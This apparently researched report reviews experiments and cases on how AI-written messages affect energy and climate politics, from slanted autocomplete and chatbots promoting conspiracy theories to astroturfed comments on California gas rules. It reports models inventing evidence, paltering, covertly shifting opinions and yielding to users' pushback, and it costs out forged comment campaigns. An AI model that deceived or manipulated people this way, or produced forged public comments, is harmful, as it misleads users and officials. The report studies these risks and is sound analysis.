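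On other issues, researchers have tested AI text in both directions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that stressed either benefits or harms with no summary, across four public debates. Attitudes, intentions and policy support ended up closer to the summary's stance. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle.

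### Writing suggestions on fracking

The closest thing to a test on fossil fuels used writing suggestions rather than messages. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had people write short essays while a language model suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In the second of two experiments, 1,097 people wrote about fracking, the death penalty, voting rights for felons or genetically modified organisms. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions had moved towards the favoured side since giving their opinions weeks earlier, while the control group had not.

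This is weak evidence about fracking. The reported shift covers all four topics, and each topic had only about 270 people, some of them in the control group. Each topic also had suggestions for only one side, so the experiment can't show whether the case for fracking works better than the case against it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provides a better template. It reports an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, in which one writing assistant was set up to argue that social media is good for society and another to argue that it is bad. The assistants affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

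The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, on standardised tests in schools, indicates how large the effect could be. GPT-3.5's suggestions shifted attitudes by nearly half a step on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100, which is several times the effect of reading one AI-written message. The suggestions also had more effect than a list of the model's arguments, so writing with the model seems to persuade people more than reading alone. Yet attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and warning them about the bias did not reduce its effect.

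### Opposing a policy without denying the science

Someone may oppose a carbon tax without rejecting any climate science. The tax makes petrol and heating more expensive, and they may care more about this year's bills than about warming later in the century. The first reason is a fact and the second is a matter of values, so a message that makes their case can be accurate throughout. But nobody can make an accurate case that humans are not warming the climate, because that conclusion is false.

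Some arguments combine the two, such as false claims about wind farms that people use to oppose a real planning decision. The distinction still matters because experiments on false beliefs are fairly good evidence of whether models could spread climate denial, but much weaker evidence of how well models would argue against a tax.

### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the accuracy test.

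| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

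In the first two rows, the difference between how much the model raised belief and how much it lowered it could be due to chance. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made no detectable difference, because the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Large shifts were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard the case for one.

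Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did, although a much smaller share of its claims was false. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

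Costello and colleagues ran the experiments without a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. Participants could still have overstated how much they changed their minds out of politeness, which would have inflated the effects in both directions.

Requiring accuracy cut GPT-4o's effect in favour of conspiracy theories by about three-fifths, from 11.9 points to 4.6. In 14.8% of the conversations where it should have promoted a theory, the model failed to do so and often argued against it, and belief among those people fell by 14.4 points. The average effect in the remaining conversations must then have been about 7.8 points:

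0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions. By this calculation, weaker arguments account for about half of it. The arguments still worked to some extent because a model can mislead with true statements, which psychologists call *paltering*, for example by leaving out context or putting suggestive facts side by side.

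OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote conspiracy theories, even when it was allowed to invent evidence. When instructed to promote a theory, it did so in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief among the people in these conversations fell by 14.0 points on average. This shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, but the other three models in the experiment complied between 88% and 97% of the time.

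Correction more than reversed the rise in belief. After a conversation that promoted a theory, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. However, the correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. Opponents of a real campaign could rarely do this, and a false belief may be harder to shift after a month.

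People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after their conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were told to argue for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with each, and no increase was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead, the share fell by 20.8 points.

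By analogy, a model could probably make someone who is unsure about human-caused warming more doubtful. The effect on committed believers or sceptics is harder to guess because the experiments included only people who were undecided about their theory.

The accuracy rule made little difference to GPT-4o's persuasiveness when it argued against conspiracy theories, where the facts supported it. Its effect was 12.9 points without the rule and 11.0 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Opponents of a carbon tax can also cite true facts, such as higher fuel prices, so the rule would probably not weaken their case much. Refusing to promote falsehoods would not stop a model from making that case either, and models already write for both sides of the energy debate on request.

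### Persuasion techniques in climate statements

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested false statements about climate itself, which the researchers wrote without a language model. The 5,121 participants lived in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Each read four true and four false statements and rated their agreement with the main claim of each. Three of the eight statements were plain, and each of the other five used a different persuasion technique. One pair of claims was about energy. The false claim was that the true cost of coal is lower than that of most renewables, and the true claim was that it is higher.

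The table gives the effect of each technique compared with a plain statement. Effects are converted from the original six-step scale to points out of 100.

| Technique | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority (citing unnamed experts) | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| Black-and-white fallacy (allowing only two options) | −2.3 | +1.8 |
| Appeal to popularity | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Casting doubt on opponents' competence | −2.1 | −1.0 |
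| Loaded language | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Thought-terminating cliché ("It's that simple") | −4.9 | −3.8 |
| Name-calling | −7.0 | −3.5 |

On average, the techniques lowered agreement with true statements by 3 points and did not significantly change agreement with false ones. Only appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy significantly increased agreement with false statements. Whether a statement was true affected agreement far more than the techniques did, as people agreed with true statements about 24 points more than with false ones.

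Insults and conversation-stoppers backfired on both kinds of statement, so forceful wording can make a message less persuasive. Citing experts is a more promising method for someone spreading climate denial, and a language model can invent experts in seconds.

Everyone in the experiment read both true and false statements, and nobody rated the claims without reading a statement first. The results therefore show what a technique adds to the effect of a false statement, but not how far the false statement itself shifts beliefs.

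One pair also blurs the line between falsehood and policy argument. Bruns and colleagues classed as false the claim that we cannot cut emissions enough without a significant impact on the economy. Whether that is false depends on what counts as "enough" and "significant", and people who fully accept climate science could disagree about it.

The techniques also seemed to have more influence on people with extreme views about climate change, but this may be an artefact. Bruns and colleagues compared each person's average agreement with the five technique statements and with the three plain ones. Three statements can't be split evenly between true and false, and an uneven split can look like an effect of the techniques. Suppose someone gives every true statement a 6 and every false one a 1, whatever the wording. If two of the three plain statements and two of the five technique statements are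 true, this person averages 4.3 on the plain statements and 3.0 on the others. The techniques then seem to have an effect of 1.3 steps, although they had none. Someone who gives every statement a 3 would show no effect.

### When nobody sets a stance

Most people who ask a chatbot about energy don't tell it which side to take, and when they ask about a decision, models tend to recommend leaving things as they are. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes a test with 28,800 prompts. Models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend the status quo than a change, even when the status quo was bad for the climate.

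The same habit could protect existing climate policies, such as a carbon tax. But cutting emissions mostly means replacing things such as gas boilers and coal plants, so advice that favors the status quo probably works against climate action on balance, to the extent that people follow it.

In a longer exchange, the user's opinion may determine which side a chatbot takes. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which models answered about 90% of climate questions accurately in English but quickly gave in when users pushed back. A sceptic who argues with a chatbot may therefore get it to agree. Czarnek and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their model to address people's reservations. Results from chatbots instructed this way may overstate how much an ordinary one would change a sceptic's mind.

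AI editing pushes posts towards climate action. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve Twitter posts that accepted or denied climate change, and turn arguments about nuclear energy into posts. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software then judged which side each version took. The table shows how often the new version took the opposite side from the original, for five of the models.

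| Model | Climate: denial to acceptance | Climate: acceptance to denial | Nuclear: against to for | Nuclear: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.7% | 6.4% | 27.3% | 0.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 50.1% | 3.5% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.7% | 4.1% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 3.3% | 14.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.9% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 1.6% |

The other four models had the same pattern on both topics. The climate figures come from very few posts, though. The accuracy scores that Tsirtsis and colleagues report for their software imply that only 26 posts denying climate change were usable, and a model rewrote each of them 15 times. Some of the switches may also come from sarcasm, since a model that tidies up a sarcastic post can easily reverse its meaning.

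The main analysis left out posts whose position was completely reversed, because a writer would probably notice and reject the change. Gemma-3-12B still shifted the wording of the remaining posts towards accepting climate change. The topics did not include carbon taxes or oil drilling, so it is unclear whether models would also soften posts that accept the science but oppose climate policy.

Small edits could add up on a social network. In a mathematical model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, users repeatedly average their original opinion with the AI-edited posts of people they follow. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

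long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Here the one-off shift is the average change that AI editing makes to people's original opinions, λ is the weight people give to their own original opinion, and *m* is the weight that an edited post keeps on its writer's opinion. With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, a one-off shift of 2 points grows to about 3.8. The formula assumes that AI edits every post, and the evidence for it comes from equations and simulations rather than studies of people.

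Companies can change which side a model favours with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues used posts about abortion to test the guidelines that the social network X gives its model Grok for explaining users' posts. Grok's explanations supported the writer's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. Removing one guideline, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary", closed most of that gap. The same guideline might affect how Grok explains posts about climate, where the mainstream view is the scientific consensus, but the test covered only abortion.

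## How can AI-written messages be used to manipulate energy politics?

The best-documented danger is that mass-produced messages will mislead officials about what the public wants, without changing public opinion. In disputes over gas heating in California and a gas pipeline in North Carolina, officials received emails in the names of residents who later said they had not sent them. The emails came through companies that sell AI writing tools, but nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote them.

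### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a gas company uses a language model to write an advertisement that reads, "We oppose this rule because it would add a $50 fee to every new gas water heater." The fee is real, and the company's name is at the bottom. This is ordinary persuasion, whether a person or a model wrote it, because readers know what is being claimed and who is claiming it, so they can weigh the argument for themselves.

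Manipulation takes away something people need to judge a message, and falsehood is one way to do this. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that opponents in the Southern California dispute incorrectly described the proposed rules as a "ban" on gas appliances. The invented advertisement names the actual fee instead.

A campaign can hide its sponsor. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (Kubinec and Mahajan, 2025) found that much of the advertising that diverts concern about climate change came from organisations with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry.

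Sending a message in a real person's name without their consent is worse than a gas company speaking for itself, because it attributes to that person words they didn't write. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) quotes Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, California, on an email that air regulators received in his name: "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

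Finally, influence can bypass people's judgement. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested slanted writing suggestions that shifted users' opinions even though most users thought they were balanced. By contrast, someone who reads a signed advertisement knows that a company is trying to persuade them.

It is not always clear whether a message is manipulative. An advertisement that mentions a policy's fee but not the reduction in smog is true but one-sided, like most political advertising. Opponents can answer it, though this is much harder when nobody knows who is behind a message.

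### Chatbots compared with balanced deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge AI influence without agreeing on which opinions are correct. It compares a chatbot's effect on opinion with that of a *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. If the chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as the poll, that is some evidence that it informs people rather than manipulating them.

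In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed an assigned policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to argue for a side.

Twelve of the 65 proposals were about energy and climate. They came from a 2021 deliberative poll of 962 people and included ending emissions from coal by 2035, building wind and solar power faster, and encouraging new nuclear plants. The other political proposals were about voting, taxes and benefits, and the rest were about chatbots.

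Across the political proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as after deliberation (p = 0.02). People who talked about travel showed no such pattern (p = 0.46). Hewitt and colleagues don't report energy results separately, so the match for energy could be better or worse than average.

The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

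The benchmark compares people's final opinions without measuring how they reached them. If deliberation increases support for offshore wind, a chatbot could also increase it by inventing cost figures, and it would score well. The 2021 poll is also an outdated standard for energy, since Republican support for prioritizing renewables has fallen sharply since 2020. A model acting as a discussion partner may also behave quite differently from one that a campaign has told to argue for drilling.

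### Changing opinion, or only its appearance

A campaign can try to influence energy policy by changing many readers' minds slightly. A single AI-written message moves support by about two to four points out of 100, which rarely changes the outcome unless a vote is close.

A campaign can also make officials think that public opinion has changed when it hasn't. Making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens is called *astroturfing*, after a brand of artificial grass. It works best where few people normally speak up. If an agency usually gets five comments on a proposal, a few hundred look like widespread opposition.

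A message can help manipulate energy politics if it looks as though a resident wrote it, even if its argument persuades no one. Identical wording is the most obvious sign that hundreds of emails come from one campaign, and a language model can remove that sign by wording each email differently.

Organising people to write to officials is not in itself astroturfing, and unions, churches and environmental groups regularly do this. If residents have read a message, agree with it and choose to send it, the view is theirs even if someone else drafted the words. The important facts are whether the named senders consented and whether the organiser was open about its role.

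People can fake public comments without generative AI. About 18 million of the 22 million comments that the US Federal Communications Commission received on its internet rules in 2017 were fake, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and green regulations have drawn large volumes of comments, often produced with automation and AI.

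### The Southern California gas appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have required electric heat pumps to make up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

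It was wrong to call the rules a "ban", because people could still have bought gas heaters, though a 90% target would have made them much rarer. The local gas utility, SoCalGas, opposed the rules, as did estate agents' associations and chambers of commerce. In Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*, SoCalGas defended its outreach as a regular part of any rulemaking.

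Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the software firm CiviClick to generate opposition. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, but he has not said who paid for the campaign. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their work in a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. They ran two rounds of outreach because the district amended the rules halfway through, and the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages.

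On 6 June 2025, the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, against its staff's recommendation.

The volume of emails had made the district suspicious. One email thanked its executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address, although that could also happen if a platform sends emails with people's consent.

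District staff contacted 172 of the named senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, separately reached four people, who all said they had not sent the emails, according to QOSHE's repost. Some of those four may be among the three who told the district they knew nothing about the comment.

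Of the 172 people the district contacted, five replied, and three of them said they had not agreed to a comment. These replies don't show that three-fifths of the 20,000 comments were forged. The other 167 people did not reply, so the number of the 172 who had not agreed could be anything from 3 to 170. People who discover a strange email in their name may be especially likely to reply, or they may take the district's enquiry for a scam and ignore it.

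### Did AI write the comments?

Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers them to clients for personalising messages. The firm also denies sending any email without consent. By its account, it uses AI to ask real people how an issue affects them and then draft an email from their answers. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. Klink described the messages as "real emails from real voters".

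The firm's figures are compatible with this. If CiviClick did contact half a million people, one message for every 25 people contacted would produce 20,000 messages. High volume alone is therefore not evidence of forgery.

There are also reasons to doubt the denial. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of it. CiviClick has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and in the sponsored interview Clevinger contrasted its "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with standard form letters. But personalisation doesn't prove that a language model was involved, since software can also personalise messages by filling in templates or combining stock paragraphs.

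In June 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that the district had found the emails suspect after examining their language and metadata, but had not definitively concluded that AI generated them. Headlines that call them "AI-generated comments" therefore overstate the evidence. Whether the named people consented matters more for judging manipulation, because a letter sent in someone's name without their consent is forged even if a person wrote it.

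### Did the comments change the vote?

*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. They pointed out that an agenda item usually gets a handful of comments. Klink, a consultant, said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but he is hardly a neutral witness because he benefits from being seen to have won.

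Clevinger put the winning margin at one vote, but one switch would have produced a 6–6 tie, and two would have given the rules a majority of those voting. With a result that close, many things could have decided it. In the weeks before the vote, the area's top federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting, where many opponents cited the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid.

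No board member appears to have said publicly that the emails changed their vote. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived. An experiment could better measure the effect of comments by showing officials the same proposal with different numbers of them, but it would not show whether the emails affected this vote.

The board sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for reconsidering them. In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. A group of 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys in March. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. California's governor had signed SB 1159, a law on AI and public participation, by the end of September,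 according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The Bay Area case involves far fewer emails. The regional air district was considering when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million households. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by a business association called the Bay Area Council, used the platform Speak4 to email the district's board members. Speak4 advertises AI features, but it is again unclear whether AI wrote these emails. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent.

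Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 emails were sent through the software company. That number includes everyone whose email went through the platform, so it is not a count of forgeries. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green reports that regulators took note of the opposition, but this doesn't show that the emails caused the recommendation.

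Chevron, which owns an oil refinery in the area, gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had reported the disowned emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is not evidence that Chevron funded them. Chevron did not comment, and the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. The Council says it favours incentives and consumer choice over mandates.

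In North Carolina, the pipeline company Williams wanted local support for expanding its Transco gas pipeline. In 2025, the commissioners of Forsyth County received hundreds of near-identical emails supporting the expansion. Two commissioners replied to some of the apparent senders, who said they had not written the emails and did not know what they were about. This account comes from the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Mass Emails Eroded Support For A North Carolina Pipeline*, an excerpt from a report by E&E News.

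Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) also traces these emails to CiviClick. The company said that senders had used a web page where they could check the draft first. But a Williams employee told commissioners that people had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure, and he did not confirm that each had agreed to the specific message, which asked the county to back 24 miles of new pipe.

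The campaign may have lost Williams support, as commissioners grew suspicious of it, partly because the emails had near-identical wording. A language model could easily have varied the wording. In nearby Davidson County, commissioners who had backed the pipeline in 2024 decided in December 2025 to oppose it unless regulators addressed environmental concerns. WUNC (2025), a public radio station, reports that the board's chair attributed the reversal to concerns raised by residents, so it should not count as a reaction to the emails.

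### Advertisements near refineries and pipelines

Fossil fuel companies also try to influence local decisions openly or half openly through advertising. Kubinec and Mahajan studied about 1.2 million Facebook and Instagram advertisements related to climate and the environment. Meta, which owns both platforms, publishes the location, age and gender that each political advertiser chose to target. The researchers used language models to help classify the advertisements, but did not investigate whether AI had written any of them.

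The researchers looked for *political greenwashing*, their term for advertising that draws public concern about climate change away from policies that would be costly for fossil fuel producers. Much of it targeted left-leaning communities near fossil fuel assets, where a company may face an unfavourable decision. The researchers had expected older people to be targeted in particular, because older people vote more and own more. They report that the advertisements do target influential demographic groups. They found comparatively little sign of attempts to shift national opinion.

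The scores behind these findings are uncertain. The statistical model confidently identified only 3.1% of the advertisements as political greenwashing and 18.7% as free of it, leaving more than three-quarters unclassified. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because Kubinec and Mahajan noticed that fossil fuel companies' advertisements often mention "natural gas" and built the score to rise when that phrase appears. Companies that sell gas, and the places where they advertise, will therefore tend to score highly. The targeting of particular communities is still informative, but a local gas company promoting its product could account for some of the pattern.

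Language models would make this kind of local advertising easier. A company could have a model write separate advertisements for several age groups in every town near a pipeline, instead of a few regional versions. The company could also have the model write in a different style for each allied organisation, so that readers would be less likely to notice a common sponsor.

A company that used AI to write political advertisements would still have to buy space on Meta's platforms, and the advertisements would still appear in Meta's public library. Tailoring the messages to their readers would probably not make them much more persuasive, as experiments have found little benefit from matching text to a reader's age or party.

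### What it costs to change a mind

The cost of a persuasion campaign depends on writing, delivery and how many people respond:

cost per changed mind = (writing cost + messages sent × delivery price) ÷ (messages sent × share read × share of readers who change sides)

RumbleUp, a company that sends campaign text messages, describes a local candidate who sent roughly 11,000 texts for $636.81, or about 5.8 cents each. At that price, a campaign would pay about $5,790 to send 100,000 texts. If one recipient in five read the text and 2% of those readers switched from opposing a policy to supporting it, the campaign would change 400 people's minds.

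The table uses invented writing costs of $1,000 per message for a person and $1 per message for a model. The shares of people who read the message and change sides are also invented.

| Campaign | Writing | Delivery | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, written by a person | $1,000 | $5,790 | $17.00 |
| One message, written by a model | $1 | $5,790 | $14.50 |
| 24 tailored versions, written by people | $24,000 | $5,790 | $74.50 |
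| 24 tailored versions, written by a model | $24 | $5,790 | $14.50 |

If a campaign sends everyone the same message, making the writing nearly free saves only about 15%. With a million texts, the saving would fall below 2%, because the writing cost would be spread over more people. AI greatly reduces only the cost of tailoring messages, and the table includes no extra persuasion from tailoring.

Lasting change probably costs more, because a 200-word argument may cost more to send than a short text and opinions tend to drift back. If two-fifths of the effect remained after a month, as in some of the chatbot experiments, the cost would be about $36 for each person whose mind was still changed.

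Texting half a million people once, at 5.8 cents each, would cost about $29,000. On the same assumptions, that would change 2,000 minds, or about one in every 8,500 people in the Southern California district. The same money could instead be used to generate comments. If one in 25 people contacted sent an email, the board, which usually receives a handful of comments, would receive 20,000, at about $1.45 each. CiviClick used several channels and has not published its costs, so this is not an estimate of what Klink's campaign spent.

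Forged comments would be even cheaper, because a model can write them for almost nothing and a campaign that steals names doesn't have to pay to contact the supposed senders. This gives a dishonest campaign a financial reason to skip asking people whether they agree, which is the step that makes organised comments legitimate.

### Campaigns for clean energy

Clean-energy groups also organise comments. In the Southern California dispute, Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* urged supporters to back the gas appliance rules. It said the rules would prevent 4,000 early deaths. The district later put the figure at about 2,500, perhaps because it had since weakened its proposal. Nothing in the appeal suggests that Earthjustice used AI or sent comments without consent.

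No AI-written comment campaign for clean energy has become as prominent as these three cases. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because environmental groups did much to publicise the three cases and have less reason to investigate their allies. The tools are available to both sides. *CiviClick AI*, a Product Hunt profile in the company's name, lists progressive groups among CiviClick's clients.

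The gas appliance rules also drew thousands of supportive comments, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, a reposted Sierra Club press release. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether the people named on those comments sent them.

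## Which safeguards reduce the influence of AI-written messages?

Telling readers that AI wrote a message seems to have little or no effect on how much it persuades them. Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to change their minds works better, and in recent experiments it cut the persuasive effect of a conversation by roughly a quarter to a half. But such warnings can also make accurate arguments less persuasive, and nobody seems to have tested them on short written messages about energy. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require an AI label or the name of a sponsor, and they do little about forged comments to regulators.

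### Labels on written messages

Labeling a message as AI-written lets readers discount it for that reason. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether they do. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words, written by GPT-4o, on one of four policies. The climate message argued against geoengineering, large-scale technical intervention to cool the planet. The others were about importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, and making social media companies liable for harmful posts. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

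| Author named | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 |
| None | 9.35 |

People's views shifted by an average of 9.74 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label compared with no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label might have reduced persuasion by a fifth at most. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who were told who wrote the message, 92% believed what they were told, so disbelief can't explain the result.

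The 9.74 points are not comparable with the two to four points that a message typically adds in a controlled experiment. Gallegos and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so the figure is the change between two answers, and the survey reminded people of their first answer when it asked again. The researchers also chose issues on which few people have firm opinions. These features affect all three groups equally, so the comparison between labels is still fair. Its result may not carry over to a carbon tax or fracking, on which many readers already hold a party position.

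Older readers were a partial exception. In the older half of the sample, the message moved people 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one. "Older" is relative, since the average participant was about 40. But a labelling law would add an AI label where there was none, and for that comparison the 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues reports a difference of only 1.36 points, which could easily be chance. Among Republicans, the AI label seemed to make the message 4.7 points more persuasive than no label, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

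Labeling a message as AI-written could plausibly help it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which people read an argument against their own position. They were more open to it when they thought AI had written it, partly because they assumed that AI has no wish to persuade anyone. Being more open to an argument is not the same as changing one's opinion, but a campaign trying to reach the other side might welcome the label.

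Other work suggests that labels can make accurate text less convincing. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that such labels make readers doubt headlines even when they are true or written by people. They also note that when platforms mark only some false news as false, readers find the unmarked false items more believable. Similarly, once readers expect AI text to be labelled, they might more easily mistake unlabelled AI text for human writing.

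### Why images may be different

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that labeling an AI-generated picture reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. People can take a realistic picture as evidence that something happened, and learning that software made it removes that evidence. But learning who wrote an argument about fuel prices doesn't change how good the argument is.

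Suspicion may hurt climate campaigns more than labels do. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Everyone read a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI-generated picture of a disaster such as a flooded city. In the first two experiments, realistic pictures made people feel more fearful, sad and guilty, but also more pressured. These people were not significantly more or less willing to make personal sacrifices for the climate than people who saw only the text.

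The third experiment, with 1,494 people, added a group whose picture was labeled as AI-created. Willingness was measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants saw | Average willingness to make sacrifices |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Unlabelled picture, believed to be a photograph | 4.9 |
| Unlabelled picture, suspected to be AI or unsure | 4.3 |
| Picture labelled as AI-generated | 4.6 |

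Bünzli and Eppler conclude that realistic pictures backfire when viewers suspect AI and nobody has disclosed it. But they randomised the picture and the label, not viewers' suspicion. People who already distrust climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake, and they would be less willing to make sacrifices whichever picture they saw.

Combining the two unlabelled groups restores the random comparison. Only 148 people took the picture for a photograph. If each of the three original groups had about 500 people, the average for everyone who saw an unlabelled picture was

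(148 × 4.9 + 352 × 4.3) ÷ 500 ≈ 4.5

The unlabelled picture seems to have lowered scores in this experiment, though the same pictures had no significant effect in the second one. People who saw it averaged about 0.3 steps below the text-only group, or 5 points on a 0–100 scale, which is probably more than chance. The label did not lower scores further, as people who saw the labelled picture averaged 4.6.

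Suspicion that AI was involved may weaken a written message less than it weakens a picture. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message, yet the unlabelled message persuaded about as well as the one credited to a human expert. However, the disaster pictures were also meant to frighten people, while the messages cited statistics and experts, so a frightening AI-written story might meet as much resistance as a picture.

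### How people judge campaigns that use AI

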